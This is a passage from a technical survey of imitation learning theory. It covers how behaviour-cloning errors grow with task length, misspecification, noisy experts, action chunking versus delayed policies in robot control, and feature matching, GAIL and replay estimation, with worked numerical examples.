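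At the other extreme, a learner might make no mistakes in 99% of the expert's runs and disagree with the expert at every step of the remaining 1%. Then ε is also 1%. The quadratic theorem bounds the extra cost by 0.01 · H², but the true extra cost can't exceed 0.01 · H because only 1% of the runs go wrong. Reducing the recordings to a per-step error rate and then bounding the cost from that rate can therefore loosen the bound by up to a factor of H.

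Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari game. They trained policies with log loss, varying the number of demonstrations and the length of the task. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss didn't depend on the length on Walker2d, and it fell slightly as the task got longer on BeamRider. They also ran experiments on language generation, where the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and log-loss cloning is ordinary next-token prediction.

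### When the learner cannot represent the expert

These results assume that some policy in the learner's class acts exactly as the expert does, but often none does. A human driver hears a siren that a camera-only car can't detect, and a small language model may be unable to reproduce a large one. Researchers call this misspecification, and more data can't remove it.

In *To Distill or Decide*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested whether misspecification could explain the growth in errors, using simulated tasks with a walker, a dog and a humanoid. The expert could see the robot's full state, but the learner had only the last three observations, which may not reveal it. They varied the horizon between 50 and 450 steps and scaled the rewards so that the total stayed between 0 and 1. Even with this scaling, the loss rose with the horizon, strongly for behaviour cloning and less strongly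 for DAgger, a method that asks the expert for the correct action in states the learner reaches.

Foster and colleagues had found that errors depended little on the length of the task in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of growing errors than a shortage of samples. The comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the cause, because the two groups used different set-ups. For example, Song and colleagues trained with squared error on the actions, while Foster and colleagues used log loss. Training learners with and without the full state on the same tasks, with the same loss, would be a cleaner test.

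Song and colleagues also give a simple theoretical example of how this can happen. Suppose a sensor shows the wrong state with probability δ, the robot's next state is completely random, and every state requires a different action. Earlier readings don't help the learner work out its current state, so it can't avoid occasional errors. With δ = 0.001, the chance of at least one misreading is 1% over ten steps, 10% over a hundred and 63% over a thousand. More demonstrations would not lower these figures.

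Even when the class contains a policy that is almost as good as the expert, log loss may fail to find it. Suppose the learner has to choose between two policies:

- Policy A copies the expert perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000. In the other run, it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 1%.
- Policy B gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 99.6% in every run.

Policy A has an average log loss of 0.0046 per step and Policy B has 0.0040, so the learner picks B. But A departs from the expert in only about 0.1% of runs, while B does so in 4% of ten-step runs, 33% of hundred-step runs and 98% of thousand-step runs. Log loss penalizes A heavily for being very wrong at every step of one rare run, and the penalty grows with the length of that run. If A had given any recorded action a probability of zero, its log loss would have been infinite.

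Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out how bad this can get. They compare the learner's squared Hellinger distance from the expert with that of the best policy in the class:

D²(learner) ≤ C · D²(best in class) + an error that vanishes with more data

If C is 1, the learner eventually does as well as the policy class permits. In some constructed, well-behaved problems, however, log loss makes C grow at least in proportion to the run length H. If the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 0.001, the learner's distance can approach the maximum once runs reach about a thousand steps.

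The recordings themselves contain enough information to avoid this. The ρ-estimator, a procedure from statistics, keeps C constant however long the runs are, because it compares policies by their distributions over whole runs. But it requires solving a difficult min-max problem, which makes it impractical for large models.

Rohatgi and colleagues also made log loss more robust. They smoothed the probabilities so that no single action could produce a very large penalty, and used cross-validation to choose among the resulting policies. This brings C down to roughly H, but it requires the probabilities that the expert gave to its actions, which a recording of a human doesn't contain. They proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including methods such as DAgger, can do fundamentally better.

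Faster algorithms outside this family can't remove the dependence on length either, at least for autoregressive linear models, a simple type of sequence model that predicts each token from fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for these models can make C grow more slowly than every power of H. When there are only two tokens, more computing time can improve accuracy. For any constant k, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce C to about H/k, so with k = 10 and a thousand steps, C would be about 100 instead of 1,000. All of these are worst-case results. A learner that can come close enough to the expert may do well even with a large C, because C multiplies a small number.

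Recordings also don't show which unavoidable mistakes matter most. A robot that can't copy the expert everywhere might have to choose between braking late at a wall and taking a corner too wide. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the robot has to interact with the environment to find out which mistake is worse.

Misspecification can also come from how a designer encodes the actions. Many systems turn continuous motor commands into a limited set of tokens, so the learner can only approximate the expert's command. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), an encoding with a low error on the expert's data may have much larger errors once the robot acts for itself, if small changes in the state abruptly change the encoded action. Dividing the range of each command into simple bins is less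 prone to this problem.

### When the expert is noisy

Misspecification can't fully explain why cloning does poorly in practice. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that methods that query a teacher still beat cloning even when the student language model has the same architecture as its teacher. They propose that the teacher's own mistakes cause this gap.

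In this model, the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and a noisy one with probability η. The learner sees only the resulting runs but has to match the good policy. If noise sends the expert off course early in a run, the rest of the run contains states that the good policy might never have reached. A run of H steps is free of noise with probability (1 − η)ᴴ, so noise-free runs are rare when tasks are long.

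Sriraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), even if the learner knows η and exactly how the noise works. At η = 1%, this factor is 1.1 for ten steps, 2.8 for a hundred and about 24,000 for a thousand. The requirement becomes severe once η is well above 1/H. If the learner can query the noisy expert in states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with H.

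This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues, who judge the learner against the same policy that produced the recordings. Log-loss cloning still learns the noisy expert efficiently, but it copies the noise as well.

Sriraman and colleagues tested their query-based method on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The method did about as well as cloning when there was little noise. It did much better than cloning when the expert's additions were corrupted 20% of the time, or when the teacher wrote its solutions at a sampling temperature of 4, which makes its choice of words far more random.

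### Running for longer than the recordings

In all these theorems, each demonstration lasts for the full H steps on which the learner will be judged. A bound without H therefore means the number of demonstrations needn't grow with H, but each one still has to get longer. At 50 steps a second, 3,400 demonstrations take less than two hours to record if each lasts 100 steps, and about 79 days if each lasts 100,000.

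If the recordings stop after 1,000 steps, the guarantee covers only those steps. The Hellinger distance measures the difference between the learner's runs and the expert's over the same period, so two policies that act identically for 1,000 steps and then differ completely have a distance of zero. Using the same rule to choose actions at every step helps beyond that point only if the later states resemble the recorded ones.

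The guarantee can be extended to longer tasks if the robot regularly returns to its starting situation. Suppose a patrol robot has a 1% chance of departing from the expert during 1,000 steps, and after each such stretch without a departure it is back in the same situation as at the start of a recording. Its chance of a departure is then 9.6% over 10,000 steps and 63% over 100,000. Keeping that chance at 1% over 100,000 steps would require a chance of about 0.01% per stretch, which takes a hundred times as many recordings according to the log-loss bound. For an endless patrol, this bound gives no useful guarantee with any finite number of recordings, because it always allows some chance of a departure in each stretch.

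## Error growth in continuous control and the use of action chunks

A patrol robot that only chooses between left and right can copy the expert's choice exactly, but one that sets its steering angle is always off by a little because the angle is a real number. The quadratic bound and the log-loss result both rely on limiting how often the learner and the expert disagree, so they guarantee nothing when the two disagree at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that sees n exact values of a function whose slope is at most 1. Its typical error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of predicting a new value exactly stays at zero. Rounding the actions doesn't avoid the problem, because the rounding error can grow during a run.

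### When errors fade and when they grow

Suppose the learner's robot is x millimetres from where the expert would be. Each step multiplies this distance by a, and imperfect copying adds another millimetre:

x′ = a·x + 1

A robot that starts on the expert's path is (aᵗ − 1)/(a − 1) millimetres away after t steps.

| Steps | Distance if a = 0.9 | Distance if a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 16 mm |
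| 50 | 9.9 mm | 1.16 m |
| 100 | 10.0 mm | 138 m |

With a = 0.9, the distance never exceeds 10 mm. Even an endless patrol can therefore have a useful error bound, although the robot departs from the expert at every step. With a = 1.1, copying the expert more accurately hardly helps, because cutting the error per step to a tenth gives only about 24 more steps before the robot is a metre off.

Control engineers describe the first case with the idea of incremental stability. Take two runs of the same machine, one with states x and inputs u, the other with states y and inputs v. The machine is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for all starting states and inputs,

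‖xₜ₊₁ − yₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − y₁‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − vₖ‖

where k runs from 1 to t. The effect of a different start or a different input then fades by a factor of ρ per step. The scalar example meets the condition for a = 0.9, with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, and fails it for a = 1.1.

A machine is open-loop stable if it meets the condition while running a list of inputs without feedback from the state. It is closed-loop stable with the expert if it meets the condition while the expert reacts to the state. A walking robot usually falls over without feedback, so it is stable only in the closed-loop sense. A robot arm that receives target positions is typically open-loop stable, because fast low-level controllers pull it towards each target.

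Even if a machine is stable in both senses, a learner's reactions may amplify a deviation. If the machine follows x′ = 0.9x + u and the learner responds to a deviation x with u = 0.2x, the deviation grows by 10% per step.

### A lower bound for stable machines

Simchowitz and colleagues' main theorem shows that recordings of a good expert may not contain enough information to prevent such reactions. The machine and the expert in their problems are deterministic and smooth, and the machine is stable both by itself and with the expert. The learner has n recordings of H steps but doesn't know the machine's dynamics, and it can't practise or ask the expert anything. Let ε be the error that a good learner can achieve in the expert's own states. For any learner that produces "simple" policies, there is then a problem in the family with

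extra cost ≥ c · min{1.05ᴴ · ε, 1/(ML²)}

where c doesn't depend on H. A simple policy has no memory, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. L limits how strongly the average action responds to the state, and M limits how abruptly that response changes.

The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 for 50 steps and 131 for 100. In one version of the problem, ε falls in proportion to 1/√n, so if the task gets 100 steps longer, the learner needs about 17,000 times as many recordings to keep the first term of the bound constant.

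The theorem restricts the policy but not how the learner found it, so it covers behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning from recordings alone, and offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the cost function. It doesn't cover GAIL, which also learns by acting in the environment.

If the machine may be open-loop unstable, the worst-case growth factor becomes 2ᴴ. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for every kind of policy, including those with memory. The theorem applies only to machines with enough state variables, about 43 for a 100-step task.

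### Two machines with identical recordings

The proof for stable machines uses two machines that the learner can't distinguish. Each has a position y along a line and a sideways offset z. With the parameter values from a later experiment, they move as follows:

| | Next z | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1.125z + 0.1875y + input | −0.1875z + 0.75y + input |
| Machine 2 | −0.969z + 0.1875y + input | 0.75y + input |

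Half of the recordings start on the line, where z is zero. On both machines, the expert applies a sideways input of −0.1875y, which keeps the robot on the line, so these recordings are the same for both machines. The other recordings start in a separate region, from which the expert reaches the point y = z = 0 in one step and stays there. The right action in that region is a complicated function of the starting state. The learner gets it slightly wrong and arrives with a small sideways offset, and no recording shows how to correct it.

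A smooth policy responds to a small offset z with a sideways input of roughly k·z, for some constant k. If the learner also copies the expert's input of −0.1875y, each step multiplies the offset by 1.125 + k on machine 1 and by −0.969 + k on machine 2. The offset shrinks only if the factor is between −1 and 1, and no k can achieve this on both machines because the factors differ by 2.09. The best compromise, k = −0.078, makes the offset grow by 4.7% per step on both machines.

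Both machines are stable if left alone, so doing nothing would be safe. But machine 1 is stable only because y and z influence each other, and the expert's input on the line cancels the influence of y on z. A learner that copies this input removes what keeps the machine stable, and the recordings don't include the correction the expert would use instead.

Policies that aren't simple can avoid this error growth. Suppose the offset follows either x′ = 1.1x + u or x′ = −1.1x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. If it alternates between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x, an offset of 1 mm grows to at most 2.2 mm before it disappears. Choosing the sign at random also works with high probability, and a learner that knew the dynamics could choose a stabilising policy directly.

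When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a simulated machine, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings kept falling, but it performed worse in actual runs. Random actions did better than the learned policies over long runs because the machine's own stability kept errors from accumulating.

### Executing several actions at once

Action chunking means predicting a sequence of actions from one state and executing several of them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that long enough chunks remove the exponential growth in error if the machine is open-loop stable. The learner's total squared error over a run is then at most its squared error on the expert's recordings times a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

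The scalar example shows how this works. The real machine follows x′ = 0.9x + u, but the learner behaves as if it followed x′ = 0.3x + u. Its response u = 0.2x would be harmless on the imagined machine, where a deviation would halve at each step. On the real one, a learner that looks at every step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 each time. If it plans from one state and executes ℓ actions, it instead plays 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on, and the deviation at the end of the chunk is

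(1.5 · 0.9^ℓ − 0.5 · 0.5^ℓ) · x

For ℓ = 4 this is 0.95x, and for ℓ = 8 it is 0.64x. Over 48 steps, an initial deviation of 1 mm grows to 97 mm if the learner reacts at every step but shrinks to 0.07 mm with chunks of eight. Within a chunk, the planned inputs fade and the machine's own stability then reduces the deviation.

The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the machine and the policy. But the robot has to execute the chunk, because a policy that predicts eight actions and carries out only the first before predicting again is memoryless, and the lower bound still applies to it. The theorem also assumes that the learner's policy would be stable on the learner's model of the machine. Zhang and colleagues didn't enforce this in their experiments and only trained networks to predict several actions.

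They trained policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions on 100 recordings of 64 steps from a six-dimensional version of the two-machine problem. All the policies had a training error of at most 10⁻⁶. When the policy that acted on a new observation at every step was run, its errors could still grow exponentially, and chunking reduced this growth.

A second test used Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. The expert was a trained policy without memory or randomness, and the learner saw the full state. With 50 or 100 recordings, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, whereas predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. The success rate fell again with very long chunks, since a robot executing 32 actions at 20 per second goes 1.6 seconds without using new observations.

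### Recording how the expert recovers from noise

Chunking can't fix error growth in an open-loop unstable system, because deviations keep growing while the robot executes each chunk without feedback. Such a system needs different data. Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the expert's actions in some recordings. The robot executes the noisy action, but the recording stores the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot into states that ordinary demonstrations don't visit, and the expert's next actions show how to return to the usual path.

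The noise doesn't have to cover every possible state. A learner's errors reach the machine through its inputs, as the noise does, so both push it in the same directions. The noise also spreads the recordings most in the directions where errors grow fastest.

If the expert and the system it controls are both smooth, and the expert keeps the system stable, then a learner trained on half clean and half noisy demonstrations has an error that grows at most linearly with the horizon H. The noise must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth the expert and the system are, but within that limit, more noise improves the guarantee.

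The clean half of the recordings is also necessary. If an expert moves straight to a point and stays there, random noise of size σ in a machine with many inputs nearly always leaves the robot about σ away from the point. A policy could match every noisy recording and still act wrongly at the point itself, which a single clean recording would reveal.

| Machine | Growth in the worst case | Remedy | Growth with the remedy |
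|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop stable | at least 1.05ᴴ for simple policies | execute long enough chunks | none |
| Stable only with the expert | at least 2ᴴ for any policy | half clean, half noisy recordings | at most proportional to H |

Zhang and colleagues tested noise injection on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in runs of 300 steps. With enough noise, cloning did about as well as DAgger and as DART, which adapts the noise to the learner's errors. Noise injection needed only one round of data collection, while DAgger and DART used five. At the largest noise level, where each motor command was off by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, training on the expert's intended actions still worked, but training on the noisy actions the robot executed failed badly. Chunking also failed on HalfCheetah, as the theory predicts for a machine without stabilising low-level controllers.

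### Chunks or older observations

Two research groups challenged the stability explanation in August 2026. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what the robot saw k steps earlier.

They proved that chunked and delayed policies reduce error growth equally in the worst case. Their theorem assumes smooth dynamics that need not damp errors, and a learner that predicts the expert's later actions as accurately as the next one. Under these assumptions, a policy that uses the current state can lose on the order of 2ᴴ · ε, while chunked and delayed policies lose at most on the order of (k + 1)^(H/k) · ε. For a task of H = 100 steps, the first factor is about 10³⁰. The second is about 26 billion for k = 10 and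 2,601 for k = 50. Chunked and delayed policies reduce error growth because they use older states, which have accumulated less error. Growth is still exponential in H for a fixed k because the theorem doesn't assume the stability that Zhang and colleagues rely on.

Lazzati and colleagues then trained policies on human demonstrations of simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations for each of the 90 tasks in Libero-90. The table gives success rates in per cent, using the best chunk length and the best delay for each task set:

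| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Chunked | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Fixed delay | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| Random delay at each step | 93.6 | 71.8 |

The delayed policy beat chunking on Libero-90 but did much worse on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues explain the gap by likening a chunked policy to an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations, but a fixed delay uses only one of these predictions. Choosing a new delay at random at each step recovered most of the gain from chunking. This randomized policy also matched or exceeded chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm, with 50 test runs per policy. Combining several separately trained chunked policies raised success on Tool Hang further, to 87.6%.

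Human demonstrators' actions also depend on the past. On Libero-90, an observation from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted the human's action better than the current observation did. In one task, the human stopped for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, then pulled. Suppose such a pause always lasts nine steps and the robot sees the same picture throughout. A memoryless policy that copies the human's action frequencies pulls with a probability of 10% at each step. It has a 34% chance of pulling within the first four steps and a 12% chance of still waiting after 20. A chunk or a delay can reproduce the pause more accurately.

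But chunking didn't reliably help most on the tasks where the human depended most on the past, so Lazzati and colleagues conclude that this dependence explains only part of the gain. Their results also depend on the control rate. Delayed policies matched chunking in the main experiments, which ran at 15 to 20 actions a second, but not at 50 to 60.

### Whether the robot needs to act without looking

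Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, changed the expert instead. Their policies took the last two camera frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot executed before the policy received new frames. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. When the demonstrations came from a scripted or trained expert that didn't rely on older history, executing one action at a time worked best on all four.

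They then added hidden waits of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements to the scripted expert on a furniture-assembly task, and longer execution became useful again. The policy saw only two frames, so it couldn't tell how long it had waited or how often it had tried to align the table leg, and it sometimes repeated the alignment movements until time ran out.

Zeng and colleagues varied the amount of data to measure the role of growing errors. With 100 demonstrations from the history-free expert, executing four actions at a time worked best, so growing errors did matter. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions changed little. Three rounds of 40 expert corrections also had only a slight effect with the history-free expert and no noticeable effect with the history-dependent expert.

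They suggest two reasons why Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped on Tool Hang with a memoryless expert. First, the learner had at most 100 recordings. Second, the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made the recorded behaviour depend on history.

Giving the policy a longer memory reduced the need for long chunks. On the furniture task with 1,000 demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which executed six. With 500 test runs for each policy, a gap of this size could still be chance. The change was larger on two real tasks, with 20 trials per setting:

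| Frames seen | Actions executed | Dispensing one pill | Sliding paper into a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

Seeing 12 frames and executing two actions gave only 75% on both tasks. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra data that a longer memory requires.

The amount of data may also explain part of the disagreement between the two August studies. Lazzati and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task on Libero and found that policies with a long memory typically do very poorly, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used at least 200 and found that such policies did best. Both groups found that policies using only the current observation fail in large part because human demonstrators' actions depend on the past, and that growing errors add to the problem. They also agree that a robot running at 10 to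 20 actions a second can often do as well choosing a new action at every step as it does using action chunks, provided it uses earlier observations.

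## Matching the expert's long-run distribution of states

Action chunks, delays and longer memory can all slow the growth of copying errors, but they don't let a robot detect when it has drifted away from the expert. A robot can detect this drift by practising. It runs its current policy in a simulator or in the warehouse itself, compares the states it reaches with the expert's, and changes the policy where they differ. Practice teaches the robot where its own actions lead but not what the expert would have done there, so all information about the goal still has to come from the demonstrations or from assumptions.

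### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng compare learner and expert through their feature expectations. Suppose k features, each between 0 and 1, describe a state s, such as whether the robot is at its charger. With φ(s) for the list of features, the feature expectations of a policy π are

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ)]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s), a policy's value is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are a distance ε apart, their values differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

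The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations, cutting each demonstration off once the remainder is negligible. With γ = 0.99, a feature's total can lie between 0 and 100. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the ratio of this range to the permitted error. This explains the factor 1/(ε(1 − γ))² in Abbeel and Ng's formula for the number of demonstrations. The formula also contains a factor k, because the errors in k features add up.

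The simpler of their two algorithms, the projection method, works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations. Call this point μ̄.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, which rewards the features that the expert has more of.
3. Compute the best policy for these weights and its feature expectations μ.
4. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ.
5. Stop if μ̄ is within ε of μ_E. Otherwise go back to step 2.

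Suppose the expert spends 30% of its discounted time at the charger and 40% in the east aisle. The robot can spend at most 90% of its discounted time at the charger or 80% in the aisle, because it has to drive there first. Its first policy visits neither, so the Euclidean distance between its pair of time fractions, (0, 0), and the expert's, (0.3, 0.4), is 0.5.

| Round | Weights (charger, aisle) | Best policy | Remaining distance |
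|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.40 | Stay in the aisle | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0 | Stay at the charger | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.11 | Stay in the aisle | 0.09 |

None of these policies resembles the expert, so the final answer is a mixture. Before each run, the robot picks one of the policies at random and follows it to the end. If it stays at the charger in a third of its runs, stays in the aisle in half and visits neither in the rest, its averages over all runs match the expert's exactly and the guarantee holds. But the robot never visits the charger in two thirds of its runs, so the mixture fails the goal "keep returning to the charger for ever".

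Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²), times a logarithm. In a driving simulator, 30 rounds were enough, with a single two-minute demonstration of each of five styles. In the most careful style, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and never hit another car. The learned policy spent 60.4% of the time there and collided in 0.01% of steps. The method also copied a style that aimed to hit other cars, in which the demonstrator collided in 11.7% of steps and the learner in 13.3%.

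On a grid of 16,384 squares, the learner only had to match 64 averages, one for each region, and a few demonstrations brought it close to the expert. Copying the expert square by square took far more demonstrations. But the learner could plan with the exact transition probabilities, and it could have learned nothing more from practice.

### Using a classifier as the reward

Matching features guarantees nothing if the expert's reward depends on something the list of features leaves out. GAIL replaces the fixed list with a neural network that looks for any difference between learner and expert. The network D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. In Ho and Ermon's objective, the classifier and the policy pull in opposite directions:

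min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The first two terms are largest when D classifies the pairs well. The policy is trained to make them small, and the last term favors policies whose actions are less predictable. Training alternates between updating D and moving the policy a small step towards higher reward, where the reward for a pair is −log D(s, a).

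For a given policy, the best possible classifier is

D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a)/(ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_expert(s, a))

where ρ is the occupancy measure. If the expert spends 4% of its time at the charger and the learner 8%, D is 2/3 there and the reward is 0.41. If the learner spends only 2% of its time there, D is 1/3 and the reward is 1.10. The learner is therefore drawn to places it visits less often than the expert does. With the best classifier in place, the first two terms equal the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. This divergence is zero only if the measures are the same.

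Once the learner's distribution of state-action pairs matches the expert's, the classifier D outputs 1/2 everywhere and every pair earns the same reward, 0.69. The final classifier therefore doesn't describe the expert's goal, and an engineer who moves the charger can't use it to plan a new route.

Ho and Ermon derived this objective from inverse reinforcement learning. They proved that inferring an unrestricted reward and then optimising it, with a bonus for unpredictability, gives a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Different restrictions on the reward, such as Abbeel and Ng's restriction to linear rewards, lead to different ways of measuring the mismatch between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's. With four demonstrations, a version of feature matching reached the expert's level on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but scored −2,053 on Ant, a four-legged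 one, where random actions scored −70. GAIL scored 3,187 on Ant, about three quarters of the expert's score.

### What a random sample of recorded steps estimates

The averages in GAIL's objective are discounted sums, so early steps should count for more. A programmer who fills each training batch with steps drawn uniformly from the recordings estimates something else. If each recording has T steps, uniform sampling estimates

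(1/T) · Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t from 0 to T − 1

which is the average over a finite horizon. The occupancy measure instead includes every future step and gives step t a weight proportional to γᵗ.

Suppose the expert drives for 100 steps from the loading dock to the patrol route and then patrols. With γ = 0.99, the drive makes up 63% of the occupancy measure.

| Length of recording | Share of the drive, uniform sampling | Share of the drive, steps weighted by γᵗ |
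|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

The weighted estimate settles once the recording is long enough, while the uniform one keeps changing with the length. To correct the uniform estimate, the programmer can multiply each step's contribution by γᵗ or draw the step number t with probability proportional to γᵗ. If the recordings have the geometrically distributed lengths that Viano and colleagues assume, the last state-action pair of each is an exact sample from the occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1. These corrections make the estimate noisier because late steps hardly count. With γ = 0.99, a weighted average over 1,000 steps is about as noisy as a plain average over 199, if the steps are independent.

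The published algorithm of Kostrikov and colleagues samples expert steps without discount weights. Abbeel and Ng probably also left out discounting in their driving test, although their theory uses it. Every lane share they report for the demonstrator equals a whole number of steps divided by the demonstration's 1,200 steps, which is what an unweighted count would give.

Uniform sampling may even suit a robot that has to patrol all day, because the estimate approaches the long-run average as recordings get longer. With unlimited data, a learner that can represent the expert's policy recovers it under either weighting. When the match is imperfect, the weights determine which mismatches count most in training.

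The learner's steps and the expert's steps need the same weighting. Suppose the recordings last 1,000 steps, the robot practises in runs of 200, and the drive from the dock takes 100. With uniform sampling, the drive would make up 50% of the steps sampled from a perfect copy of the expert but 10% of those sampled from the recordings, so the classifier would penalise the copy even though it drove exactly as the expert did.

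### Why practice reduces the effect of the horizon

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains why comparing whole runs helps in long tasks. It describes imitation as a game in which an opponent looks for a function of states and actions whose average, or moment, differs between learner and expert. If the opponent can examine the learner's runs and finds no difference above ε per step, the learner's loss over H steps is at most on the order of εH. If the opponent can only compare actions in the expert's states, the loss can be on the order of εH². The paper gives examples where the losses are this large, so a better algorithm can't remove the gap between εH and εH².

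In the fork example from the quadratic bound, a robot with an error rate of 0.1% in the expert's states takes the wrong turn in 10% of its 100-step runs, at an expected cost of 10. Across its runs, it spends 10% of its time in the dead end, where the expert never goes. To reduce this mismatch to 0.1%, it has to take the wrong turn in only one run in a thousand, which lowers its expected cost to 0.1.

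These bounds assume that the learner has the expert's true averages. With few recordings, it has only noisy estimates, and matching them too closely can do harm.

### Matching the noise in a small sample

*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states. The expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability. The robot then stays in that state, earning 1 point per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Suppose that, by chance, 55 of 100 recordings end in state 2. A learner that matches the recordings as closely as possible will sometimes take a different action from the expert, so that it too ends up in state 2 in 55% of its runs. In a 1,000-step task, it will score about 50 points less than the expert on average. Behaviour cloning matches the expert's average score because it repeats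 the action the expert took.

An error of five percentage points is typical for 100 recordings. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recordings, so the loss is on the order of H/√N.

Replay estimation reduces this noise by generating more runs that are consistent with the expert's recorded actions:

1. Split the recordings into two halves and train a cloned policy on the first half.
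2. Run the cloned policy many times in a simulator, and keep each run up to the first state where the policy is unreliable.
3. Estimate the expert's averages from the simulated portions, and use the second half of the recordings for everything that comes after an unreliable state.
4. Train a policy to match the combined estimate.

In the two-state example, thousands of simulated runs bring the estimate close to 50%. The method extends MIMIC-MD, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for a known environment, to problems without a finite list of states. An engineer can judge reliability by training several cloned policies and checking whether they agree.

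The table compares the three approaches on a tabular problem with 100 states, 100 steps and up to 1 point per step. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the pattern matters.

| Recordings | Cloning, \|S\|H²/N | Plain matching, H√(\|S\|/N) | Replay, the smaller of \|S\|H^(3/2)/N and H√(\|S\|/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
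| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Plain matching has a better guarantee than cloning when recordings are scarce, but a worse one when they are plentiful, because cloning's error shrinks with 1/N instead of 1/√N. Replay is at least as good as either, however many recordings there are. In tests on simulated robots, Swamy and colleagues found that replay could nearly reach the expert's level where plain matching made hardly any progress. Replay needs an accurate simulator, because an inaccurate one would add errors that more simulated runs would not average out.

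### When a single recording is enough

Plain matching often works much better than you would expect from the table. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, trained policies on Hopper from one recording and measured each policy's loss, which is how far it fell short of the expert. A negative loss means that the policy did better than the expert.

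| Length of task | Loss, cloning | Loss, distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Their explanation relies on a special structure in which some states are good and the others are bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 point and can lead to any other good state, while every other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state. The robot can never leave the bad states. A hopping robot that falls over and can't get up is roughly in this position.

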